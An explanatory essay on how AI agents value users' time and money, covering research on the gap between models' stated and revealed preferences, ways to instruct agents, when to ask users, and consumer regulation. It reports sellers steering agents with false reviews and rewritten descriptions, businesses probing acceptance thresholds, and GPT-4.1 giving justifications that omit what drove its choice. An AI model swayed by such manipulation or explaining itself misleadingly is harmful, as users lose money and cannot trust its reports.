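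A clear goal may have helped the stronger models resist persuasion. Some businesses in the market added false awards, invented reviews or warnings about competitors to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, whereas GPT-4o and two small open models sent more of their customers' money to these businesses. In ABxLab, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 reacted strongly to sellers' messages. The newer version may simply be better, but its task was also clearer. It had to meet a list of requirements at the lowest price, while the ABxLab agents had to find the "best" product and could count a seller's praise as evidence.

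Developers could prevent agents from stopping too early by having ordinary software collect proposals for a fixed time and then show the model all of them together. The right length of time depends on the user. Someone who needs a new kitchen can wait a week for ten quotes, but a hungry customer may not want to wait another 20 minutes to save a dollar on tacos.

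## Do models choose what they say they value?

Nearly all the prices in the previous sections come from models' choices. A user could instead ask her agent what an hour of her time is worth, but a model's answer to a general question can be a poor guide to what it then chooses. If the agent answers €15, she will probably expect it to refuse €5 for an hour's wait, but it might accept.

### Principles, scenarios and consequences

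Three kinds of evidence bear on what a model values. A model can state a principle, such as that an hour of its user's time is worth €15. It can make a choice in a described scenario, such as one about a refund from an imaginary clinic. Or it can make a choice with real consequences, where an appointment is moved and someone has to sit in the waiting room.

Most experiments on time and inconvenience use hypothetical scenarios. The users in the studies by Cedro and colleagues and by He and colleagues were fictional. The drives that GPT-4o ranked in *Valuing Time in Silicon* and the hotel stays that Reusens and colleagues offered were also hypothetical. The closest thing to a stated principle is Qwen3-32B's answer when Arcanjo and colleagues asked how much a traveller would pay to save an hour.

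The online shopping experiments come closer to real consequences. In ABxLab, an agent's clicks changed what was in the cart, and in *Magentic Marketplace*, an agent's payments determined how much a simulated customer gained. But no real customer received a late parcel or missed a meal in either experiment. The Lyft customers did have to live with their choices, but they were people rather than AI agents.

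Real consequences matter in research on people because someone who has to pay may answer more carefully than someone who is only imagining it. This reason applies less clearly to agents, since the user bears the consequences of a bad decision whether or not the model treats her as real. The more important difference may be that a deployed agent has to read a cluttered inbox or website and carry out several steps, while a model in an experiment reads one tidy paragraph and answers with a word.

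### *Alignment Revisited*: from principle to scenario

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured the gap between the principles models state and the choices they make in described scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions that each set two principles against each other. One was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. Each question had ten paraphrases, and a model's stated preference for a principle was the share of its 11 answers that favoured that principle.

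The researchers then put the model in 124 concrete situations and changed one detail at a time. GPT-4.1 answered yes to the general question about sacrificing one life. When it controlled a self-driving car, it swerved into one person to spare five pedestrians but refused to swerve into two people, although that would have saved a net three lives.

To measure the gap, Gu and colleagues compared how often a model favoured a principle in general, P(A), with how often it followed the principle in the scenarios, P(A | scenarios):

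D = |P(A | scenarios) − P(A)|

In a worked example, a model favours paying people by contribution in 9 of 11 general answers (0.818) but in only 5 of 10 scenarios (0.5), so the gap D is 0.318. The table shows the average gap for each type of preference.

| Type of preference | General questions | Scenarios | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 4 | 24 | 0.241 | 0.423 |
| Risk | 6 | 39 | 0.466 | 0.260 |
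| Equality and fairness | 5 | 23 | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Reciprocity | 4 | 23 | 0.617 | 0.288 |
| Other | 4 | 15 | 0.321 | 0.632 |
| All | 23 | 124 | 0.371 | 0.355 |

The share of answers that favoured a principle differed on average by more than 35 percentage points between the general questions and the scenarios. The domain closest to shopping is risk, which includes a choice between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100. None of the five domains covers waiting or inconvenience.

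The abstract mentions four models, but the paper lists three and reports gaps for two. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84 percent of the general questions in most domains. They suspect its developers trained it to avoid committing to principles. Neutrality may also be the better answer to a question that is too general, such as what an hour of someone's time is worth, since that can depend on the hour.

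Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D_KL = Σ P(i | scenarios) × log₁₀[P(i | scenarios)/(P(i) + 0.001)]

The sum runs over the two principles, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The worked example gives 0.111. The averages were 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini, which the researchers interpret as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. This interpretation goes too far, because both measures come from the same counts of answers. The divergence is very large when a model often chooses something in the scenarios that it almost never endorsed in general. One of GPT-4.1's scores is exactly 3.000, the value the formula gives when the model never endorsed a principle in general but followed it in every scenario. Adding 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would have made that score 4.

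Some of the gaps also aren't really contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and the matching scenario has the model choose a partner as "Peter" or "Kate". A model could answer that most people care more about looks and still choose differently as Kate. Another general question is whether pay should depend on contribution, but its scenarios are about why a less productive employee wants equal bonuses. GPT-4.1 attributed selfish motives to a colleague and a fairer reason to itself. This double standard hardly bears on how companies should pay people.

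The dating scenarios are more useful as a warning about models' explanations. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when answering as Peter and the higher earner when answering as Kate, although Peter and Kate had the same looks and income. When the researchers asked it to justify Kate's choice, it wrote about compatibility and never mentioned gender. An agent could give an equally plausible reason for accepting a refund and leave out what led it to accept.

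### When the gap depends on the questionnaire

Other comparisons have also found gaps between models' stated values and their choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked values such as privacy by how often GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured them in dilemmas, then compared this with the models' own rankings when asked directly. The two rankings correlated at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but favoured it most often in the dilemmas. Their choices also varied less across contexts than their direct answers did across wordings, which is a reason to trust the choices more if the two disagree.

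However, the size of the gap depends on which answers the researchers permit. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models reply that two values were equal or that the answer depended on the situation. When models could give these neutral answers only to the general questions, their stated rankings matched their choices much better, because weak preferences dropped out of the comparison. When they could also give neutral answers in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation between stated rankings and choices fell to about zero or below.

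When a study of agents forces a yes or no answer, the model has to act on a preference it may barely have. But an agent with a refund offer also has to choose, unless it can ask the user or let the offer lapse without harm.

### *AI Revealed Preferences*: doing the chosen task

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the choices in *Alignment Revisited* were hypothetical and so did not show what a model does when its choice has consequences. They had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then perform the one they chose.

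In the first experiment, one task was always twice as long as the other. A model might choose between putting 40 or 80 words in alphabetical order, or between writing 40 or 80 crossword clues. Three of the six types of task were tedious and three were creative. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the difference had a correlation of 0.83 with a public index of capability. Among the nine that did not reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

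The second experiment used 180 questions from Quora and 20 generated by Llama 3.3 70B. To get the generated questions, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had Llama produce questions that could have prompted those texts. Nearly all the models preferred the generated questions, which mostly invited abstract reflection. All 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgments and requests to recommend a product or service, and the second tendency is a drawback in a shopping assistant. In the third experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from different industries. They preferred scientific and technical work most, and real estate, retail and finance ranked near the bottom. The researchers cut off responses in this experiment at 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, but the models did not know this when they chose.

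Position bias was strong in some models. Listing a professional task first multiplied Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing it by 257. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and removed the effect statistically, as *PriceBench* did with hotels.

These choices had consequences, since a model that picked 80 words had to sort them. It is unknown whether this matters to the model, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. They use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another.

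### Whose time is it?

A model that avoids sorting long lists will not necessarily protect its user from long waits. When an agent answers a refund offer, "Yes" and "No" take the same effort to produce, whether the delay is five minutes or five hours. Its preferences about its own work therefore give it no reason to favour either answer. Similarly, a secretary who hates filing may be careful or careless with an employer's time.

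The results also can't show whether models that avoid tedious tasks put a higher price on an hour of a user's time. Only Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 appear in both this study and the one by Cedro and colleagues, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

A preference for less tedious work could still affect the user indirectly. An agent that prefers shorter versions of long, repetitive tasks might compare only five of 40 repair quotes. The user would then pay more, even if the agent valued her time correctly. But the models in these experiments weren't choosing for a user whose money was at stake. Wang and colleagues also cite an attempt to improve models' work by offering them outcomes they prefer, which had no reliable effect. A choice between two options may therefore reveal little about how hard a model will work on other tasks.

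### The missing experiment

A search of research papers found no experiment that asks a model what a user's hour is worth and then observes what it chooses for that user. Arcanjo and colleagues did not compare Qwen's hourly sums with its own choices.

The closest work compares two ways of asking models for a monetary value. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a user's preferences and asked for the most the user would pay for a particular flight, flat or hotel room. In separate prompts, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another.

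A model's answers about the same choice should agree. Suppose it estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and up to $460 for flight Y, which costs $340. She would gain $100 from X and $120 from Y, so Y could cost $20 more before she was indifferent between them. If the model answers $50 when asked directly how much more Y could cost, the two figures differ by $30, or about 9 percent of the flights' average price.

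Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. The two methods gave detectably different answers in 42 percent of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and in 77 to 88 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The answers favoured opposite offers in 6 of 48 comparisons for Opus 4.8 and in one for GPT-5.5.

The researchers also looked for the single set of values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and flats, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, so this comparison between products is loose. The models tested are recent, so the problem is not limited to those of 2024. The experiment did not include people, who also give inconsistent answers to questions like these, and it cannot show which of a model's answers is closer to what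 the user wants.

### Testing the price of an hour

A direct test for time could reuse the waiting-room scenario. The researchers would first ask the model, "What is the least this user should accept for waiting an hour?" In other conversations, they would make yes-or-no offers for the same wait, from, say, €0.50 to €60, and estimate the model's indifference point. The question has to specify the same wait as the offers because, if asked generally about the value of the user's time, the model might consider an hour of work or travel instead.

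The conversations should be separate because, as Gu and colleagues point out, a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written in the same chat. A second version could ask both questions in one conversation to test whether naming a figure changes the model's later choices.

The researchers would then repeat the whole test in about ten wordings that contain the same facts. Suppose the model's stated figure varies between €12 and €18 and its indifference point between €1.50 and €3. These ranges are far apart, so the wording cannot explain the gap. If the ranges were €3 to €20 and €1 to €12, they would overlap, and a difference between two single answers would mean much less.

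Finally, a model could receive the same offers in a working email account with a calendar, where accepting one would move the appointment. If the users were volunteers who actually waited and kept the refund, the model's choice would have consequences for them.

### A model that says €15 and accepts €2

Suppose a model says that an hour of a user's time is worth €15 but then accepts €2 for an hour's wait. One acceptance proves little. If its indifference point really were €15, the logit model from the first section would put the probability of accepting €2 at:

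P(accept) = 1/(1 + (15/2)^b)

Here b measures how sharply the model responds to money. The probability is about 2 percent if b is 2 and about 12 percent if b is 1, so the researchers should repeat the offer and vary the sum.

Suppose they do, and the indifference point is €2. The model will usually accept refunds of €3, €6 and €12 for three separate waits. If €15 is the right value for this user, she receives €21 for three hours worth €45 and is €24 worse off. If €2 is right, she gains €15, and the only fault is that the model told her something misleading. The gap between the two figures doesn't by itself show which one to correct.

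Part of the gap could be a reasonable response to context. The €15 might be the value of an ordinary hour, while the offer concerns a free day and a comfortable seat. A good agent should value the user's time less in that situation. Giving the model the same description with both questions would rule out this explanation.

Noise from the wording is another possibility. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) measures this noise, and its current version tests four open models from 2026. The models chose between flights that cost $200 or $350 and took two or five hours, and Mohammadi estimated the value of an hour under 1,024 versions of the question with the same meaning. The estimates ranged from $44 to $57 for Gemma 4 31B and from $47 to $86 for Meta's Muse Glimmer. Even for Muse Glimmer, the highest value was less than twice the lowest, whereas €15 is seven and a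 half times €2.

That comparison may understate the noise. In Mohammadi's questions, the faster flight saved three hours for $150, or $50 an hour, and most of the estimates are close to $50. GPT-4o's value of travel time also followed the prices offered, so the fixed prices may have kept these estimates close together. In the older waiting-room experiment, just putting the request in the first person raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's price almost sixfold, so a ratio of seven and a half would not be very surprising for such a model.

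A third explanation is that the €15 never guided the choice. The model may have written a plausible sum for an hour, perhaps because its training texts often mention wages of that size, and then answered the offer for another reason, such as a habit of accepting refunds. There is some evidence of a similar gap between stated values and choices in agents that use websites. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes agents that named a value such as sustainability in their reasoning and found options that fitted it, but often chose whatever was expedient. Agents that received no instructions about values leaned towards cheaper options.

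Researchers could check whether the stated figure is related to the choice by changing a fact that ought to matter. Suppose they add that the user is paying a babysitter, and the stated figure rises from €15 to €30. If the indifference point stays at €2, the stated figure probably has nothing to do with the choice. If the indifference point rises to €4, the model takes the babysitter into account in both its stated figure and its choice, but on different scales. Researchers could also ask the model whether the user should turn down the refund. A model that answers yes both to this and to whether the user should accept the refund is mostly agreeing with whatever it is asked.

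If the gap remains after all these checks, the model is inconsistent in the ordinary sense, because it puts two prices on the same hour given the same facts. The results from Ford and colleagues make this quite likely for many models, though the largest typical error they found was under half the price of a room, far smaller than a gap of seven and a half times.

### Are unstable answers preferences at all?

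All of this assumes that a model has preferences in the first place. Mohammadi argues that researchers often mistake a reaction to the text of a question for a preference about the options. In one example, Muse Glimmer had a 43.8 percent chance of choosing a cheap, slow flight over a fast, expensive one. After he added four invisible characters to the question, the chance rose to 53.1 percent. Repeating the original question would not have revealed this, because a model's probabilities change only when the text changes.

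He also divided the credit for each answer among the words of the question, according to how much adding each word changed the answer on average. The prices and travel times together received a median of 8.6 percent of the credit in Muse Glimmer and 37.7 percent in Gemma 4 31B. The rest went to other words, such as the labels and the instruction to answer with a letter. The shares for prices and times are partly low because they make up only four of the question's 49 pieces. Removing a price or travel time from the full question also changed the answer several times as much as its share suggests.

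Under the original wording, Muse Glimmer was more likely to choose the cheaper flight when the prompt said it "costs only $200" than when the word "only" was left out. Across all 1,024 versions of the wording, adding "only" raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in the rest. A researcher who tested a single version could have reported a human-like bias that another version would have reversed.

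Models do respond to the options when the options differ enough. In ten of Mohammadi's 16 flight questions, one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, and all four models favoured the better flight in all ten. Buchanan and Foster likewise found that their twelve models almost never preferred an investment that was plainly worse, and that the models' rankings hardly ever went in a circle. If a user's agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a seller could charge her a little for each swap and bring her back to where she started.

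Wang and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer circular choices on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circular choices. On the professional tasks, the evidence for this trend was weak once they excluded models with a strong position bias. Greater capability therefore seems to make choices more coherent, but not equally in every kind of decision.

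Both sides can be right, because they have different standards for what counts as a preference. By Wang and colleagues' definition, a model that reliably takes €40 over €2 for the same wait has a preference. Saying that a model values an hour at €5.32 is a much more specific claim, and it fails if a harmless change of wording changes the figure to €2.49, as happened with GPT-4o.

Users need to know which decisions depend on the phrasing more than whether the word "preference" applies. Across all the wordings a developer tries, a model might accept every refund above €12 and refuse every one below €2, but change its answers in between depending on the wording. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting a single price, and the user would know to decide on a €5 offer herself.

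## Telling an agent what your time is worth

A user can tell the agent what an hour of her time is worth, so that it doesn't rely on the model's default price. How much effort she should put into this depends on how much she would lose if the agent used the wrong price.

### What a wrong price costs

Suppose a user values an hour at €15, and any offer from €0 to €20 for an hour's wait is equally likely. An ideal agent would accept the offers above €15 and refuse the rest. An agent with a lower threshold t would also accept offers between t and €15, and an offer of y euros in that range leaves her 15 − y euros worse off. Averaged over all offers, her loss is:

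(1/20) ∫ₜ¹⁵ (15 − y) dy = (15 − t)²/40

In the waiting-room experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from about €0.20 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about €11.09. Their average losses per offer would be:

(15 − 0.20)²/40 = €5.48

(15 − 11.09)²/40 = €0.38

An agent that refuses every offer misses the ones above €15. These make up a quarter of all offers and would each gain her €2.50 on average, so refusing them costs her €2.50/4, or about €0.63 per offer, averaged over all offers.

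All three losses are relative to the ideal agent, which would gain her €0.63 per offer. With the €11.09 agent she still gains about €0.24 per offer, but with the €0.20 agent she ends up €4.85 worse off than if no offers had arrived.

A rough price is good enough for most purposes because the loss grows with the square of the error. A threshold €2 too low costs her 10 cents per offer, while one €10 too low costs €2.50. Any threshold below €10 is worse for her than refusing every offer.

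Always refusing does well here only because the user values her time highly. A user who would wait an hour for €5 would lose €5.63 per offer with an agent that always refused, 93 cents with the €11.09 agent and 58 cents with the €0.20 agent. The €0.20 agent is the best of the three for her, but the worst for the user who values an hour at €15.

### Stating a price or showing past choices

The simplest instruction is a number, such as "Don't accept less than €15 for an hour's wait." Models seem to follow explicit limits well. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how shopping agents chose among eight products in a mock online shop. When the instructions set a budget or named a colour or brand, the newest models made almost no mistakes. Telling them to ignore a product's position on the page had little effect. A firm limit may therefore work better than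 asking an agent to be less biased, although the study did not test limits on time.

A user who gives the agent a number still has to get it right, and many people have never thought about what an hour is worth to them. She could instead describe herself, but such descriptions pushed some hotel-booking models to extremes. She could also let the agent infer what her time is worth from her earlier decisions.

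Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices. In their example, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out.

The analysis covers 267 American adults, who first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. In some pairs one lottery was plainly better, while others were much harder to judge. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar choices on their behalf, and they could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Next, they decided whether an agent acting for them should receive their instructions or their choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' predictions. Their bonus came from a lottery that either they or one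 of the agents had chosen, which gave them a reason to take each step seriously.

Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's 13 earlier choices and another copy the written instructions. They measured how often each copy correctly predicted the subject's new choices, and compared both with other methods.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
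| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the choices | 75% |

The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a decision out of 13. Instructions added six percentage points over the agent that knew nothing about the subject, and choices added nine.

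Two of a subject's harder choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions, but two easy ones raised accuracy only to 68 percent, since nearly everyone takes a lottery that is plainly better. The same should be true of time. An agent would learn much more about a user from her refusal to wait an hour for €12 than from her willingness to wait an hour for €100.

The main problem with the instructions was that people found them hard to write. Claude's versions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own, and predicted about as well as the choices themselves. A shopping agent could therefore draft a rule from a user's past decisions and ask her to correct it. The draft's quality would depend on the model, because GPT-5.4's instructions were no better than the subjects' own.

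Choices produced the more accurate agent for 46 percent of subjects and instructions did for 28 percent, with a tie for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest among people whose decisions broke the rules of standard economic theory. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to a larger one that is only likely, but switch when the chances of winning each shrink by the same factor. Preferences like these may be harder to put into words.

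The subjects could not reliably tell which agent was better. Excluding ties, 56 percent chose the more accurate one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. Those who chose the agent with their instructions expected it, on average, to do better, but it did worse. A user's confidence in her own instructions is therefore weak evidence that they work. She could check them better if the agent showed her what it would do with several hypothetical refunds.

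When a user's written instructions conflicted with her past choices, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. If a user writes that her hour is worth €15 but has often accepted €8 for it, the agent's decision may depend on which model she uses.

The results may not carry over to time. A price per hour is a single number, which is easier to write down than an attitude to risk, so instructions about time might work better. But a user who values an hour differently from day to day would have more to explain.

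### How much a model learns from a record

A longer record of choices does not always help. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested this with simulated customers, whose preferences they knew exactly. Each customer divided a budget between two investments. Only one would pay out, and each had an even chance of being the one. The customer valued a division of the budget as follows:

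U = w × u(better outcome) + (1 − w) × u(worse outcome), where w = 1/(2 + β)

The function u represents ordinary risk aversion, because each extra unit of money adds less to it than the one before. The parameter β represents disappointment aversion, which is extra weight on the worse outcome. If β is 0, both outcomes count equally, and if it is 0.9, the worse one gets about 66 percent of the weight.

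The researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini and Claude up to 125 of a customer's past choices and asked for recommendations on 25 new budgets. With five past choices from a typical customer, GPT-5's recommendations were on average within 5 percent of the ideal division, and they were no closer with 125. GPT-5 learned customers' risk aversion fairly well when it was strong, but it did not learn most customers' disappointment aversion. Claude learned both across most of the range. Three standard statistical methods kept improving as the record grew, so the data contained the information that GPT-5 missed.

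Very short records could mislead GPT-5 badly. After seeing one choice, it sometimes recommended putting almost the whole budget into the more expensive of two investments, although both had the same chance of paying out. An agent might similarly see a user accept €8 for an hour on an empty Sunday and then value her weekday evenings at the same rate.

Kim and colleagues advise developers to compare models against simple statistical methods, and to have a system ask for more information or make a cautious recommendation when its inferences are unreliable. To estimate how much an hour is worth to the user, a developer could fit a logit model to her past decisions and give the language model the result. The data should include only decisions the user made herself, because if the agent accepted the earlier refunds, it would learn its own valuation of an hour and treat it as the user's.

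### Why one hourly rate is not enough

Even an accurate price per hour applies only to waits under certain conditions. The user in the waiting-room experiment had a free day, a seat and snacks. An hourly rate makes the cost of waiting rise steadily, but when time is short the cost often jumps. If she has to catch a train at seven, a delay until half past six might cost her nothing, while a delay until seven would make her lose the ticket.

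Fatigue and company also matter. Someone who has just finished a night shift may want far more than €15 to stay out for another hour, while someone with a friend may be happy to spend the hour in a café. If someone has two children with them, the wait takes up three people's time. A health problem can rule out an option whatever the hourly rate.

A user could set different rates for different kinds of hour, as American transport planners do. Her rules might be €15 for an hour at home, €30 for an hour standing or walking, and no delays within two hours of another appointment. An agent with access to her calendar can apply the last rule, but it can't account for her being tired or having company unless she mentions it. More rules would cover more cases, but writing and updating them would take up time she wants to save.

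### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent can ask about whatever its rules don't cover, but each question also takes some of the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent should ask only if the expected benefit exceeds this cost. For a question q with cost c, the net value is:

V(after the answer to q) − V(now) − c

V is the expected value to the user of the best decision the agent can make with what it knows. For each question it could ask, the agent works out what it would do after each possible answer and weights the results by how likely the answers are. If no question has a positive net value, the agent acts without asking.

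Suppose an agent believes that the least a user would accept for an hour of her time is equally likely to be anything from €10 to €20, and a clinic offers her €14. Her expected loss is (14 − 10)²/20 = €0.80 if the agent refuses and (20 − 14)²/20 = €1.80 if it accepts, so it should refuse if it can't ask her. Asking would remove the €0.80 loss, so it is worthwhile if the question takes her 24 seconds, which is worth 10 cents at €15 an hour. If the offer were €11, refusing would cost her only 5 cents on average, less than the cost of asking, so the agent should refuse without asking. With these numbers, it should ask about offers between roughly €11.40 and €18.60.

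A question about a general rule can be worth more, because the answer also applies to later offers. Suppose the agent knows only that the user's price is between €0 and €20, and sets its threshold at €10. If offers are spread over the same range, her expected loss is 83 cents per offer. Asking whether she would wait an hour for €10 halves the range and reduces the loss to 21 cents. A second question, in the middle of the remaining range, reduces it to 5 cents, and a third to about 1 cent. At 10 cents a question, each of the first two pays for itself after one offer, and the third after three.

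Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping. They report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was very high. At the highest penalty in one test with Gemini, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The method relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which can be wrong. It also applies the same penalty to every question, although a real user may mind the fifth interruption much more than the first.

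Asking is less useful when the user can easily correct a mistake. In such cases, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that acting first was sometimes more efficient. They also found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions with more reasoning effort. That is a bad sign for decisions about time, because an agent can't learn that its user is tired by reasoning alone.

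*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a test of shopping agents, includes a prompt in which asking a question uses up some of the shopper's patience and a refused purchase uses up twice as much. Under those terms, if a question would settle which product the shopper wants, an agent that is more than half sure of its choice does better to show the product than to ask. Acting without asking is riskier when a clinic offers a refund, because the clinic may give away the original appointment as soon as the agent accepts.

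*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) explains that information has no positive value if it cannot change the agent's beliefs, its permission to act or the value of its options. For example, if the agent already knows that the user's price is below €20, asking her about a €40 offer only wastes her time.

The answer may also be in her emails or past bookings. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search records, continue with other work or ask. If p is the probability that the records contain the answer and α is the probability that one search finds it if it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is:

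pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

If both p and α are one half, the first search has a 25 percent chance of success, the second about 17 percent and the third 10 percent. At some point, asking the user becomes better than searching again. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply.

The same model covers several agents that share one person's attention. Each question can delay another, so no agent can decide how urgent its question is without knowing about the others. For example, a question about a refund that expires in ten minutes should come before one about the colour of a sofa, even if the sofa costs far more. In 864 simulated cases, a rule that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

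### Applying a rule, asking or declining

The following table applies this reasoning to a user whose price for an ordinary hour is somewhere between €10 and €20.

| Offer for an hour's delay | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| €25 on a free afternoon | Accept without asking |
| €3 on a free afternoon | Refuse without asking |
| €14, and she can reply in time | Ask |
| €14, and the offer expires before she can reply | Refuse |
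| €25, but she would miss a train | Refuse |
| Any sum to delay a medical appointment | Ask, and refuse if she does not reply |

A rule works when the offer is clearly good or bad and the agent can check the relevant facts. Asking the user is better when the offer is close to her price or the agent lacks a fact that could change the decision. If she can't reply, refusing a refund at least keeps the arrangement she made. But an agent that refuses whenever it is unsure will often fail a user with plenty of free time, like the one who would wait an hour for €5.

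Refusing to spend a user's money can be risky. If an agent declines to pay for faster delivery, its user keeps her money but may not have the parcel when she needs it. The agent should consider which outcome would be hard to undo.

### What shopping agents let users confirm

Commercial shopping agents have relied heavily on asking users to confirm purchases. In September 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and said that users "explicitly confirm each step before any action is taken". Payment tokens worked only for specific amounts and merchants that the user had approved. *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*, an undated help page from the payment service Link, describes the feature as available only to logged-in users in the United States buying from selected sellers.

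The user also decided how much fast delivery was worth. According to the trade publication Search Engine Land, ChatGPT showed her the merchant's delivery options, and she picked one and confirmed the final price. But ChatGPT had already influenced which merchant she saw. MacRumors' *You Can Now Buy Stuff Directly in ChatGPT* (2025) lists availability, price, quality and whether the merchant had enabled Instant Checkout as factors in how ChatGPT chooses merchants. Delivery time is not on the list, so a merchant that could deliver sooner might have lost the sale before the user compared delivery dates.

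A spending cap doesn't protect a user's time, because an agent can accept a 20-cent refund for an hour's wait without spending any of the user's money. The user would need a separate limit, such as a minimum refund per hour of waiting or a rule that the agent may not move appointments without the user's approval.

Confirmation also takes time. At €15 an hour, three 20-second confirmations take 25 cents' worth of a user's time, which is trivial when she is buying a washing machine but half of a 50-cent saving on delivery. A confirmation screen may also omit the alternatives the agent rejected.

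The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a British regulator that enforces consumer law, has begun to address agents of this kind. Its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) notes that most consumer AI has so far helped users decide but left them to act. The CMA's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), says a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

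In one of the CMA's examples, a comparison service uses an agent to ask customers for their preferences and recommend the cheapest matching deals. The business should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers, and the results should match the customer's criteria. A customer who asks for delivery by Friday should therefore not get a cheaper deal that arrives on Monday. She has a practical reason to state her limits on time, because the service can't match a criterion it doesn't have. The guidance doesn't specify what an agent should assume about the value of her time if she says nothing.

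Mistakes may also be hard to notice or challenge. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, warns in a paper on the future of agentic AI that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares options, accepts terms and pays almost at once. It adds that users may find it hard to contest an agent's decision to deny them a refund. Responsibility is less clear when a user's own agent makes a poor choice. Reusens and colleagues note that there is no global consensus on who is to blame.

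### Tiny refunds and identical customers

The loss calculation was based on random offers, but a business that knows an agent's threshold can offer just above it. If an agent accepts anything from €0.20, a clinic could offer €0.25 every time. A user who values her hour at €15 would lose €14.75 per offer, far more than the average of €5.48 with random offers. If the agent accepts anything from €11.09, the clinic could offer €11.10, and she would lose €3.90.

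If an agent switches sharply from refusing to accepting somewhere between €0 and €20, a business could find that threshold to within 2 cents in ten offers by halving the remaining range each time. These are predictions from the models' prices. The experiments do not test whether real businesses would do this, and competition or concern for their reputation might stop them.

Allouah and colleagues found direct evidence that sellers can also exploit agents by rewriting product descriptions. They recorded which products three models bought in 200 trials per category, then gave another AI model the sales figures and had it rewrite one product's description without inventing features. When they repeated the trials, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change was statistically significant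 in only a quarter of the combinations of model and product, but some gains were large, including 23.6 points for a phone case with Gemini. The AI rewrote each description only once, so a seller who kept experimenting might gain more, unless competitors did the same.

If many people use the same model, their agents may also behave alike. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for the other two models, and some stapler brands never sold. The choice of model therefore affects which products sell, but the researchers did not test human shoppers, so the results don't show whether agents' purchases are more concentrated than people's.

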